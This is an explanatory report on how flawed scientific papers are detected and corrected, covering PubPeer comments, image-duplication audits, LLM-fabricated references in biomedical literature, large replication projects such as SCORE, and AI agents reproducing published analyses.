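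Journals differ in how often they publish notices about troublesome papers. The Journal of Biological Chemistry published them for 38% of its troublesome papers and PLoS One for 36%, compared with 13% at Oncotarget. Journals were about as likely to correct a paper with manipulated images or data as to retract it. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, which examined research on a type of bleeding around the brain, found that nine of 55 corrected articles still had image problems.

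A notice that follows a comment may have another cause. Editors at Wager and Veitch's three journals had not seen the PubPeer posts, but they had issued three corrections and two expressions of concern after learning of problems from other sources. Some complaints remain unresolved for months. In *Concerns Raised Online Linger*, Yandell describes a PLOS Biology paper whose images a reader had questioned on the journal's website, with no apparent resolution seven months later. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* found "inordinate delays" and that many investigations never took place.

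Universities seem to miss much of what commenters see. Bishop's (2025) *Review of annual statements on research integrity from U.K. institutions* compared 117 institutions' statements with PubPeer comments from 2023 on papers with a lead author in the UK. The institutions reported 25 allegations of fabrication or falsification, at 13 universities. On PubPeer, 49 comments described such problems and another 28 described signs of a paper mill. At four universities, the comments involved senior researchers with several problematic papers, but none of the four had upheld a misconduct allegation against those researchers. A comment is not proof, so the universities may have been right in some cases, but the contrast gives reason to doubt that they catch most fraud themselves.

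### Whether publicity makes journals act

In the second half of 2012, Paul Brookes, a biologist at the University of Rochester, anonymously ran a blog called Science-Fraud.org, which published readers' evidence of suspicious data. Legal threats forced Brookes to close it in January 2013, with many cases still unpublished. The closure created something close to an experiment on the effect of publicity. In *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (2014), Brookes compared 274 papers that the blog had discussed with 223 that it had not. Brookes had checked the alleged problems in both sets, using forensic software for images. The people who reported the problems had also sent their complaints to journals, universities and funders.

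By December 2013, journals had retracted 16 of the public papers (5.8%) and two of the private ones (0.9%). They had corrected 47 of the public papers (17.2%) and five of the private ones (2.2%). In total, they had retracted or corrected 23% of the public papers and 3.1% of the private ones.

In PeerJ's *Interview with an author Paul Brookes*, Brookes cautioned against assuming that publicity, the obvious explanation, caused the sevenfold gap. The private papers were nearly three years older on average. Editors may be less willing to pursue an old paper, and the US Office of Research Integrity normally looks back only six years. Within the public set, though, the papers that journals neither corrected nor retracted were only one or two years older than the rest, so age probably explains only part of the gap.

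Journals also had more time to act on the public papers. Complaints about those papers arrived between July and December 2012, and complaints about the private ones between November 2012 and January 2013. If the complaints arrived at a steady pace, journals had about 15 months to act on the typical public paper and 12 on the typical private one. Again, the difference seems too small to matter much.

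A difference in the quality of the evidence is harder to rule out as an explanation. Retraction Watch noted in *Does publicly questioning papers lead to more corrections and retractions?* that the allegations may have become weaker as the blog grew more popular and more came in. The average number of suspicious images or charts per paper was similar in both sets, at 2.3 and 2.5, which is some reassurance. But outsiders couldn't check the allegations, because Brookes withheld the list of papers for fear of a libel suit.

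Brookes also could not verify for every paper that the journal had received the private complaint, and sometimes had only an anonymous correspondent's word for it. If many of these complaints never arrived, the comparison partly measures the effect of telling a journal about a problem, which would be a much less surprising finding.

Finally, the papers were clustered by laboratory. A journal or university that investigates one paper from a laboratory will often look at the others, so counting every paper separately overstates the evidence. Journals acted on at least one paper from 28 of the 75 laboratories in the public set (37%) and from six of the 62 in the private set (10%), a difference of about fourfold. The retraction figure is also sensitive to small changes, since two more retractions in the private set would have halved it.

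Publicity probably made journals more likely to act, but Brookes's data can't show by how much. Even in the public set, 77% of the papers had been neither corrected nor retracted when the study ended, which is close to the share Ortega and Delgado-Quirós found on PubPeer.

Bishop started with papers that journals had already retracted or withdrawn, taking all 800 from 2021 to 2025 that had at least 100 citations in the database Bishop used. Bishop counted a paper only if its first PubPeer comment predated the retraction, because many people post there only to record that a retraction has happened. Bishop expected 10–20% of the papers to meet this condition, but 58% did.

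This shows that commenters often noticed a problem before the journal announced one, but not that they caused the retraction, since an editor may already have been investigating. The 58% also does not apply to retractions in general. PubPeer counts 20,784 papers that had comments before they were retracted, while Bishop's source lists more than 134,000 retracted or withdrawn papers. These figures suggest that about 15% of retracted papers had earlier comments, though the longer list may include papers retracted before PubPeer existed. Mass retractions of obscure paper-mill articles probably explain much of the difference.

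### Mistaken and malicious comments

Caron and colleagues, a group of lawyers and research-ethics specialists, argue that PubPeer comments have overwhelmed US universities. Some comments are misunderstandings, and one scientist has asked PubPeer to remove posts that he considers harassment. A PeerJ reviewer of Brookes's study favored more openness but worried that an unfounded allegation can tarnish a paper and force its authors to prove a negative.

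Stell answers that critics can rarely name anyone whose career PubPeer has unjustly harmed, and that the criticisms were accurate in every high-profile case the founders knew of. Bishop read 345 comments on papers from UK universities and found that all of them followed PubPeer's rules, although authors or other commenters had convincingly rebutted some. Neither answer shows what share of comments are correct, because high-profile cases are likely to have the strongest evidence and a comment can follow the rules and still be mistaken. Bishop also argues that the comments behind retractions can't be baseless, because journals are so reluctant to retract papers. That is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to comments on papers that journals didn't retract.

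The rules for handling complaints add to the burden on universities. Under the US federal rules that Caron and colleagues described in 2024, a university that received a credible and specific allegation about federally funded work had to secure the records and open a formal inquiry. It had to wait for the full investigation that followed before it could conclude that a duplicated image was an honest error, even if a glance at the original data would have shown this. Caron and colleagues proposed letting universities ask the authors for the data first, but conceded that a university with a weak integrity office might use that freedom to dismiss good complaints.

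Bishop, again writing as deevybee (2024), replied that sleuths have the opposite experience, with universities rarely taking their reports seriously even when the evidence looks strong. Both accounts could be true, since an office with too many complaints may neglect the good ones. Bishop called for data on how many allegations reach a full investigation and how many of those turn out to be justified. Without such data, nobody can say whether most of the complaints universities receive are false alarms.

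### Legal threats

The threats against Brookes ended a blog that had covered 274 papers in six months. PubPeer has lasted longer and has gone to court to protect its commenters' anonymity. Stell calls the risk of defamation "surprisingly slight", but PubPeer's guidance warns commenters that they will lose any lawsuit they can't afford to defend. When a comment implies misconduct, moderators consider whether they would be happy to defend its truth in court.

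This caution probably improves precision, but it excludes some good evidence. A technician who saw a colleague invent data usually can't report it on PubPeer, because readers can't verify the claim. The site considers such reports only case by case and requires a signed account, which identifies the people who risk the most by reporting.

Anonymity helps critics little if editors insist on naming them. Brookes once found fabricated data while reviewing a manuscript. A different journal later published the paper with some of the problems uncorrected, and its editor refused to raise the matter with the authors unless Brookes agreed to be named. Brookes declined because the lead author sat on a panel that reviewed Brookes's grant proposals.

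### Dependence on a few volunteers

A small number of people write many of the comments. Caron and colleagues cite an analysis in which 25 users had written 17.1% of PubPeer's comments, while most users had commented only once or twice. In Bishop's sample of highly cited papers, the ten most prolific commenters were the first to comment on 27% of the papers, or nearly half of those that had a comment before the retraction. Even fewer people may be responsible than these figures suggest, because some use a new pseudonym for every post.

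If a few of these people stopped because of exhaustion, lack of money or a lawsuit, the number of problems reported could fall sharply. The PubPeer Foundation has offered $1,000 awards for selected comments, but these don't replace a salary. A small group also can't read enough papers to keep up with AI systems that produce them in large numbers, and the skill its members have practiced most, spotting duplicated images, is of little use for checking an AI-produced proof or economic model.

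Commenters' attention is also uneven. About 79% of the troublesome papers in Ortega and Delgado-Quirós's sample came from journals in the top quarter by citation impact. Papers in these journals may have more problems, or more readers may be looking for them. Flaws can also go unreported for years. Researchers studying the literature on bleeding around the brain found 243 articles with problems, some more than a decade old, and nobody had flagged 231 of them before.

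## Audits that count the errors nobody reported

In an audit, researchers check every paper in a defined sample for one kind of flaw, whether or not anyone has complained. Retraction records and PubPeer comments include only flaws that somebody noticed. An audit also finds the ones that everybody missed, so researchers can count all the flawed papers in the sample and check how many someone had already reported or corrected.

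*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, the study of research on bleeding around the brain, was an audit of this kind. It found image problems in 243 articles, 40% of those it examined. Other people had flagged only 12 of the 243, so coverage multiplied by the detection rate was about 5% in that literature. The true figure is probably lower, because auditors miss some flaws too, and other readers are likely to have missed the same ones.

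### Duplicated images

Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, audited 20,621 papers that mentioned Western blots, published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. Elisabeth Bik, then at Stanford, checked the photographic images in every paper for cases where the same picture, or part of one, represented different experiments. Her two coauthors then reviewed each suspected case independently. The team counted a paper only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90% of the papers Bik had picked out.

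They flagged 782 papers, or 3.8%. In 29% of these, the authors had reused an image unchanged, which can easily happen by accident. In 46%, one copy was shifted, rotated or reversed, and in 25% someone had altered the image itself, for example by copying a band from one part of a blot to another. These changes take some effort, and the team concluded that at least half of the flagged papers showed signs of deliberate manipulation.

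The sample left out papers that journals had already retracted or had corrected for the same problem, so the 3.8% is the share of papers with a flaw that journals had not dealt with. It is more than 200 times the share of articles that PubMed listed as retracted in May 2016, which was 0.017%. The comparison is rough, because many PubMed articles contain no such images and an accidental duplicate needs only a correction, not a retraction.

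The audit examined the papers at a single point in time, so it can't show how many of the 782 were later corrected. The six examples printed in the article had led to five corrections and one retraction, but the team may have chosen them because they were settled. PubPeer is a better guide. About a fifth of the papers with image problems reported there had a notice.

Other image audits have found different rates: 6.1% in the journal Molecular and Cellular Biology, 16% in Toxicology Reports and 19% in preclinical research on depression. Some of this variation reflects real differences between journals. Bik and colleagues found problems in 0.3% of papers in the Journal of Cell Biology, which inspects images before publication, and in 12.4% at the International Journal of Oncology. The rates also depend on what each audit counts as a problem. An earlier study of 120 papers from three cancer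 journals reported duplicated images in 24.2% of them. When Bik and colleagues screened 427 papers from the same journals, they flagged 6.8%, largely because they accepted reuse of an image of the same experiment. These differences make it unsafe to apply any one of the rates to science as a whole.

Flawed papers also cluster by author. Bik and colleagues checked 2,425 other papers by researchers who were first or last author on one of 559 flagged papers, and found duplicated images in 11.1%, about three times the original rate. Someone with limited time would therefore do well to start with other papers by authors who already have one flagged paper.

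### Fabricated references in biomedical papers

References are even better suited to audits than images are, because a cited work either exists or doesn't, and a program can look up millions of them. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, sometimes invent references with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. Two teams released large audits of such references in May 2026.

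Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter in The Lancet. It covered 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. Many references carry an identifier, a code that points to a work's entry in a database. The team's program retrieved that entry and compared it with the details given in the citing paper. If they didn't match, the program filtered out false alarms and then searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed the reference as fabricated if the work was in none of them, and as an ordinary referencing error otherwise.

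The program checked 97.1 million references and classed 4,046 of them as fabricated, in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of the 4,046 probably refer to real works. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, noted that the team had validated the method on 500 records but had left out "considerable details" about it. The team also did not estimate the program's detection rate, as Practical Neurology pointed out, so how many fabricated references it missed is unknown.

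In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from January and early February 2026 it was one in 277. The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, which fits the spread of AI writing tools, though the team could not rule out more activity by paper mills. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, but in a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

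Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the affected papers included 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trial reports. Doctors and clinical guideline committees rely on both kinds of paper.

By February 2026, journals had corrected or retracted only about 45 (1.6%) of the 2,810 papers with false references. None of the notices concerned those references.

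Timing partly explains that result. The rate rose so steeply after mid-2024 that many of the papers had been out for less than the 21 months a typical retraction takes. But journals had acted on about a fifth of the troublesome papers on PubPeer, and timing alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone had checked these reference lists, so editors had few complaints to act on.

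### An estimate from four archives

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three host preprints: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The fourth was PubMed Central, from which they took a random 10% of recent papers.

Their program extracted the title of each cited work and searched for it in an index built from two large databases. It found a match for 95.1% of the references. An AI model then removed references to non-academic sources such as news articles, and the program extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search. This left 1.54% without a match. The researchers looked those up in Google Scholar and counted any they still couldn't verify as unmatched.

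A real reference may go unmatched because it cites an obscure book or because the program misread the title. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before AI writing tools as a baseline. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they attributed the rise to fabrication. If, for example, 10 of every 1,000 references were unmatched in 2021 and 14 in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be four fabricated references per 1,000, though nobody could tell which of the 14 they were.

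For August 2025, this method gave the following estimates:

| Archive | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives for 2025 alone.

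The method has no precision in the sense used for the Lancet audit, because it doesn't judge whether any particular reference is fabricated. It assumes that ordinary matching errors stayed as common as they were before 2023, so the estimate is too high if they became more common. The evidence that AI caused most of the rise is fairly good, because fabricated references were more common in papers whose wording showed signs of AI use and in fields where such signs were widespread.

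Zhao and colleagues also measured how many fabricated references got past checks before publication. An estimated 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who screen submissions but do not audit reference lists. The team then followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Some of these may have been real works that the program couldn't find, so reviewers had no reason to remove them. Even so, peer review seems to leave most fabricated references for later readers to find.

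### Why the totals differ

The second total is 36 times the first, although it covers one year and the first covers more than three. The extra archives explain only a little of the difference, since PubMed Central, which both teams examined, accounts for almost two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025.

The two rates for PubMed Central also differ by a factor of about 20. Zhao and colleagues' figure of 0.27% means one fabricated reference in about 370. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, which is one in roughly 7,600, given about 39 checked references per paper.

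The main reason is probably that Topaz's team excluded references without PubMed identifiers. An invented work has no identifier, so most fabricated references may never have entered the check. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that software at the publisher or the archive may have attached wrong identifiers to those that did. The same reader described a 2025 materials science paper with nine apparently invented references, including one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The reader then searched for that pair of names and found more than 300 other suspicious papers.

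A rough calculation supports this explanation. The papers in the Lancet audit had 126 million references, and the team left out about 29 million of them, or nearly 12 per paper. The rates from the two audits would agree if, by late 2025, just over 1% of the excluded references were fabricated. Topaz has called the team's totals "conservative underestimates".

Both audits may also miss false references that have already spread, since a false reference becomes harder to detect the more often authors copy it. Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even when it can't find the work itself. An invented paper can therefore appear in the database because someone cited it. Zhao and colleagues treated a title as real if several papers cited it, and they found that entries of this kind had become much more common since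 2024.

Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the true scale of the problem, but an editor can't correct a paper on the basis of a percentage. The Lancet audit listed specific references in specific papers, which a journal needs in order to act.

### What journals do about a false reference

Journals can act fairly quickly once they know about a false reference. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe three retractions. A Springer Nature journal retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong two months after publication, at its senior author's request. The Journal of Medical Ethics took about eight months to retract an American high school student's paper, which also showed signs of manipulated peer review. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, took nine months to retract a commentary on the aging brain. All three delays are well below the median for retractions,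 though cases that reach the news are unlikely to be typical.

Editors and researchers disagree about whether a false reference should lead to a retraction. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former medical journal editors, argued in a commentary on the Lancet audit that it should, because authors are responsible for everything in their papers and retractions would make others more careful. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that it depends on how much the reference matters to the results. Topaz also favored retraction only when fabricated references are central to the conclusions, and thought a correction was more proportionate for one or two incidental ones.

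Topaz's position fits COPE's rules better, because those rules do not treat retraction as a punishment. Bauchner and Rivara's position would be much easier to apply to thousands of papers, because an editor would only have to confirm that the cited work doesn't exist. Under Topaz's rule, someone has to read each paper and judge what the reference was supporting.

### Whether fabricated references are disappearing

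On November 28, 2026, Retraction Watch suggested in the headline of its weekly list of articles that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". One plausible reason for optimism is that early chatbots produced references from memory, while most newer systems search the web first. Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, wrote in 2025 that invented references no longer seemed to be a serious problem at his institution, though he saw many reports of them elsewhere. He also warned that Google Scholar's entries for works that don't exist can mislead systems that search the web.

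In direct tests, newer models fabricate references less often, but they were still doing so as of September. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 55.4% of 24,518 responses to requests for references were fabricated. For the five models first released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined half of the requests and fabricated a reference in 21.3% of those it answered. These rates may not apply to tools that look up each work before citing it, and authors can remove false references before they submit a paper.

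Neither audit's most recent data showed a decline in fabricated references in published papers. In the Lancet audit, the rate rose from 51.3 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 to 56.9 in early 2026. Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (August 2026) reported that the share of articles by scientists in the Netherlands with fabricated references had increased sevenfold since ChatGPT arrived. But papers often take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so an improvement in AI tools during 2026 might not show up in journals until 2027. Fabricated references may well become rare in new papers, but those already in print will remain until someone corrects them.

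### Flaws that are easy to count

A false reference does not show that a paper's finding is false. The PNAS commentary's authors said they had given Microsoft's Copilot a list of PubMed identifiers to format as references and had not checked the result. If so, they may have meant to cite real papers. In March 2026, Retraction Watch covered another case, in which a correction gave an article a new list of 25 apparently real sources but left all of its claims unchanged. Even if the sources are all real, that doesn't show that they support the claims.

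Conversely, a paper with perfect references can still reach a wrong conclusion. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called fabricated references "low-hanging fruit" and considered inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations a bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues likewise think that real sources cited for something they don't say are more common than fabricated references and harder to detect. A database lookup can't find these citations, because someone has to read the source and understand the claim.

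For now, a fabricated reference is a useful warning sign. It shows that nobody checked at least part of the paper, and fabricated references are more common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators reject than in those they accept. But they are also among the easiest flaws to remove, because an author can run the same kind of lookup before submitting. If many authors do this, AI-produced papers will lose one of their most visible faults but keep any errors in their data or reasoning.

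## Repeating studies: what replication projects found and what AI agents can do

The most direct way to test a paper's finding is to repeat the study. Researchers have done this for several hundred papers in organized projects, mostly in the social sciences. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, can take over some of the work.

### The SCORE project

The largest of these projects is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. SCORE began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in Nature in April 2026. It drew on 3,900 papers that 62 social and behavioral science journals published from 2009 to 2018.

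SCORE's researchers ran three kinds of check on samples of these papers. The figures below come from *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), a summary by the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated much of the work.

| Check | Question | Papers | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Does the original analysis of the original data give the same result? | 143 | 54% of papers reproduced precisely, 74% at least approximately |
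| Robustness | Do other reasonable analyses of the original data agree? | 100 | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replication | Does the claim hold in new data? | 164 | 49% of papers replicated |

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from the 164 papers. Teams used the original materials where they could get them. Before starting, they submitted their plans to independent reviewers and to an author of the original paper, if one was willing. They collected new data for 98 papers. For the other 66, they used existing data that the original authors had not used.

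The 49% is the share of papers whose replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. For 40%, the replication found no significant effect, and for about 10% it found a significant effect that went against the original pattern.

Researchers disagree about what should count as a successful replication, so Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen measures. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Under the strictest measure, a replication succeeded if the original effect fell within its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the new data reasonably well. A replication that finds a real but much smaller effect fails this test. Under the most lenient measure, a replication succeeded if the combined effect from the original and new results was significant. This favors success because every original result was positive. The median across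 the thirteen measures was 49.3%, the same as the rate for significance alone.

The change in effect size may be more informative than any of these pass rates. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some decline was likely even if all the original research was careful and honest. Journals prefer significant results, and a small study is most likely to reach significance when chance exaggerates the effect. Chance will usually not exaggerate the effect as much in a replication.

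The robustness check showed that results can also depend on how the data are analyzed, which rerunning the original code would not reveal. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five researchers independently reanalyzed each of 100 claims, one per paper, using the original data and whatever method they thought best. Only 34% of their results came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. Most still supported the original conclusion, but 24% were inconclusive or showed no effect, and 2% showed the opposite effect.

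### Missing data and code

An outsider could not attempt to reproduce most of the papers in SCORE's sample because the data were unavailable. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 randomly chosen papers and asked the original authors when they couldn't find any. They obtained data for about 24% of the papers, and both data and code for about 20%. They obtained data for 54% of the papers in political science, 39% in economics and 3% in education.

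Success depended on what the authors had shared. A reproduction counted as approximate if its numbers were within 15% of the published ones and any p-value, the usual measure of significance, was within 0.05 of the original. With both data and code, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately and 77% precisely. With data alone, the rates were roughly 73% and 43%. When the researchers had to reconstruct the dataset from public sources such as a census, the rates fell to 38% and 11%.

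A failure in the last two groups is weak evidence against the paper, because the researchers may have guessed differently about a step that the paper didn't describe. But if readers can't tell whether a failure comes from an error or an omission, they can't correct the error.

Missing data also limits automation. Even a perfect AI agent for rerunning code could have checked only about a fifth of these papers. A much larger share of AI-produced research could be checked this way, because an AI system that analyzes data normally writes code to do so. A journal could require authors to submit the code and data without creating much extra work, except where privacy or a license prevents sharing.

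### Why a failed replication does not prove the original wrong

The simplest reason is chance. SCORE's replications were large, and the median one had a 99.6% probability of detecting an effect as big as the original. But the true effect may be smaller than the original study suggested. A simple correlation study with a sample of 545, the median size in these replications, would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25 but would miss a correlation of 0.10 about 35% of the time. The replication would then count as a failure even though the original paper, while wrong about the strength of the relationship, was right that it exists.

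The two studies may also have tested slightly different things. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behavior that used Barack Obama as a stimulus. Someone repeating it now could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice rests on a theory about why the original result occurred. If the results differ, the original authors can reasonably argue that the new study did not test their claim. Results can also differ because the replicators made a mistake.

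Success has similar limits. If both studies use the same faulty measure, they may agree with each other and both be wrong.

A journal that retracted every paper after one failed replication would therefore remove some true findings. Tyner and colleagues think the answer for any single study matters little in the long run, because evidence accumulates and explanations improve. That is a good reason not to treat one failure as conclusive, but only if somebody runs the further studies.

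### The cost and coverage of repeating studies

Usually nobody repeats a published study. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) estimated in *Replications in Psychology Research* that 1.07% of the articles published in 100 leading psychology journals since 1900 were replications. Even if each had tested a different paper, only about 1% of papers would have had a published replication. The share may have risen since then, because psychologists have become much more concerned about replication.

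Even a well-funded project can't repeat every study it selects. SCORE had 1,500 papers eligible for replication, but its teams started work on 198 and finished 164, or 11% of the eligible papers. The teams chose studies partly by whether they had the money and expertise to replicate them, so the 49% success rate may not apply to studies that are expensive to repeat.

Laboratory research is even harder to repeat. In a project on cancer biology, researchers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers but completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. None of the original papers described an experiment in enough detail to repeat it without asking the authors, and for about a third of the experiments the authors did not help or did not reply. The New York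 Times (2026) reported that fewer than half of the results the team tested held up.

Researchers also get little credit for replicating studies. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated an AI study and could not match its results, but a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. The US National Institutes of Health plans to fund replications of key ideas and to start a journal for replications. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, told The New York Times that more places to publish would not by themselves make universities value replications when they hire.

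Reproduction is cheaper because it needs no new data. The Institute for Replication, led by the economist Abel Brodeur of the University of Ottawa, organizes much of it through "replication games", one-day events where each small team works on a published paper. By late 2025 it had held 80 of these events, and more than 3,500 researchers had taken part.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) reports on the first 110 papers the institute checked, all published in 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require authors to share data and code. More than 85% of the published claims were reproducible. When the teams tried other reasonable analyses, 72% of the significant estimates remained significant in the same direction. These rates are probably higher than in the rest of the two fields, where many journals have no such requirement. The requirement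 seems to help, since the share of papers with shared materials in these journals rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% in 2021–2023.

The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, more than the share that failed to reproduce. Some were serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a wrong label on the main treatment variable. Reproducing a result can leave such errors undetected, because the same faulty code produces the same wrong number. To find them, someone has to read the code and compare it with the paper. Teams with more coding experience tended to find the results less robust, so the true rates of error and fragility may be higher than reported.

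These disputes were easier to settle than arguments over a failed replication. The institute sends each report to the original authors before releasing it, and about 95% of them responded. Disagreement remained over only 23% of the articles. Both sides could look at the same code and data, which probably helped.

The teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, including the extra analyses and a written report. A basic reproduction takes less time. It costs an average of about $365 per study at ten top economics journals, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editor, according to *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026). The New York Times puts the world's output at more than 10 million studies and other publications a year. At $365 each, checking them all would cost about $3.7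 billion, although many contain no analysis to rerun.

### Whether researchers take notice

A failed replication can correct the literature only if later authors learn of it. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) tracked citations of papers from three replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals. Papers that failed to replicate were cited an average of 153 more times than those that replicated. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure.

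Some of those citations may have concerned a part of the paper that nobody had tried to replicate. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (2021), Hardwicke and colleagues looked more closely at how articles cited four well-known psychology findings that large multi-laboratory replications had contradicted. Favorable citations of the original studies fell slightly and unfavorable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited an original study did not mention the replication. Among those that cited both and still favored the original, only about half explained why.

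Four famous cases can't represent all of psychology, but a typical failed replication gets much less publicity than these did, so it probably has even less effect. Similarly, many authors go on citing retracted papers without mentioning the retraction. As a partial remedy, journals and databases could automatically link each replication, successful or not, to the paper it tested, without an editor having to decide who was right.

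### Predicting which findings will fail

If researchers could predict which papers were likely to fail to replicate, they could spend their limited time checking those. SCORE tested whether people and machines could make such predictions.

In one of the two human methods, repliCATS, groups discussed a claim before estimating how likely it was to replicate. In the other, Replication Markets, participants traded on the outcomes. By each method's best-performing metric, repliCATS predictions were right 76% of the time and Replication Markets predictions 78%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

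Forecasts that are 77% accurate can help decide which papers to replicate first. Suppose that half of 1,000 papers would fail to replicate and that forecasters judge 77% of each half correctly. They would flag 500 papers, and 385 of those would fail. A team that replicated 500 papers chosen at random would find only about 250 failures. But the forecasts would be much too unreliable to justify a public notice, because the other 115 flagged papers would replicate.

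SCORE's three automated systems, including a prediction market whose traders were bots, did worse. None was consistently effective at separating claims that replicated from claims that didn't. Brian Nosek, executive director of the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times that the AI was "picking up some kind of signal" but would need to be far more accurate to be used alone. SCORE set out to build these systems in 2019, so we can't infer much from their results about what the newest language models could do.

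Easier checks can't readily replace a forecast of whether a paper will replicate. SCORE's researchers found that their various measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper whose results reproduce perfectly may still fail to replicate. It is also unclear whether human forecasters would do as well with AI-produced papers. Their record of accuracy comes from judging research done by people, and an AI system may make different mistakes.

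### Rerunning code with an AI agent

In 2024, the Institute for Replication ran a randomized trial of AI help. Brodeur and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published social science paper and its data and code. Some teams used no AI, while others could use ChatGPT as they wished. Members of the AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

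| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

AI assistance saved no time, and the assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI. The trial also shows how hard it is for people to detect errors. On average, the teams missed about 85% of the known errors, even though everyone knew they were supposed to look for errors.

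The AI results are now mainly of historical interest because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Later agents can install software, run code and fix problems without a person relaying messages.

AI agents improved quickly on CORE-Bench, a test of this skill. It gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks questions that, in principle, the agent can answer only by getting the code to run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent scored 19% at the hardest level in 2024, and that a later round of testing raised the record to 51%. By June 2026, the best agent had reached 100% on a revised version with 39 tasks, according to *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

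Nadgir and colleagues revised the original test because it had flaws that became obvious only when agents got good at it. They found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and shortcuts in 20, such as a results file that already contained the answer. The top agents still scored near the maximum after these fixes, and on 19 new tasks that included physics and engineering. Rerunning well-organized code is therefore close to a solved problem.

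Having an AI agent attempt a reproduction is also cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists the costs of running agents on CORE-Bench's 45 hardest tasks, one per paper. For seven models from 2025, a full run cost between $25 and $120, or less than $3 per paper. Those models succeeded on at most a third of the papers, and better agents may use more computing power. But even at ten times the price, an agent would cost less than a tenth of the $365 that a reproduction costs at economics journals.

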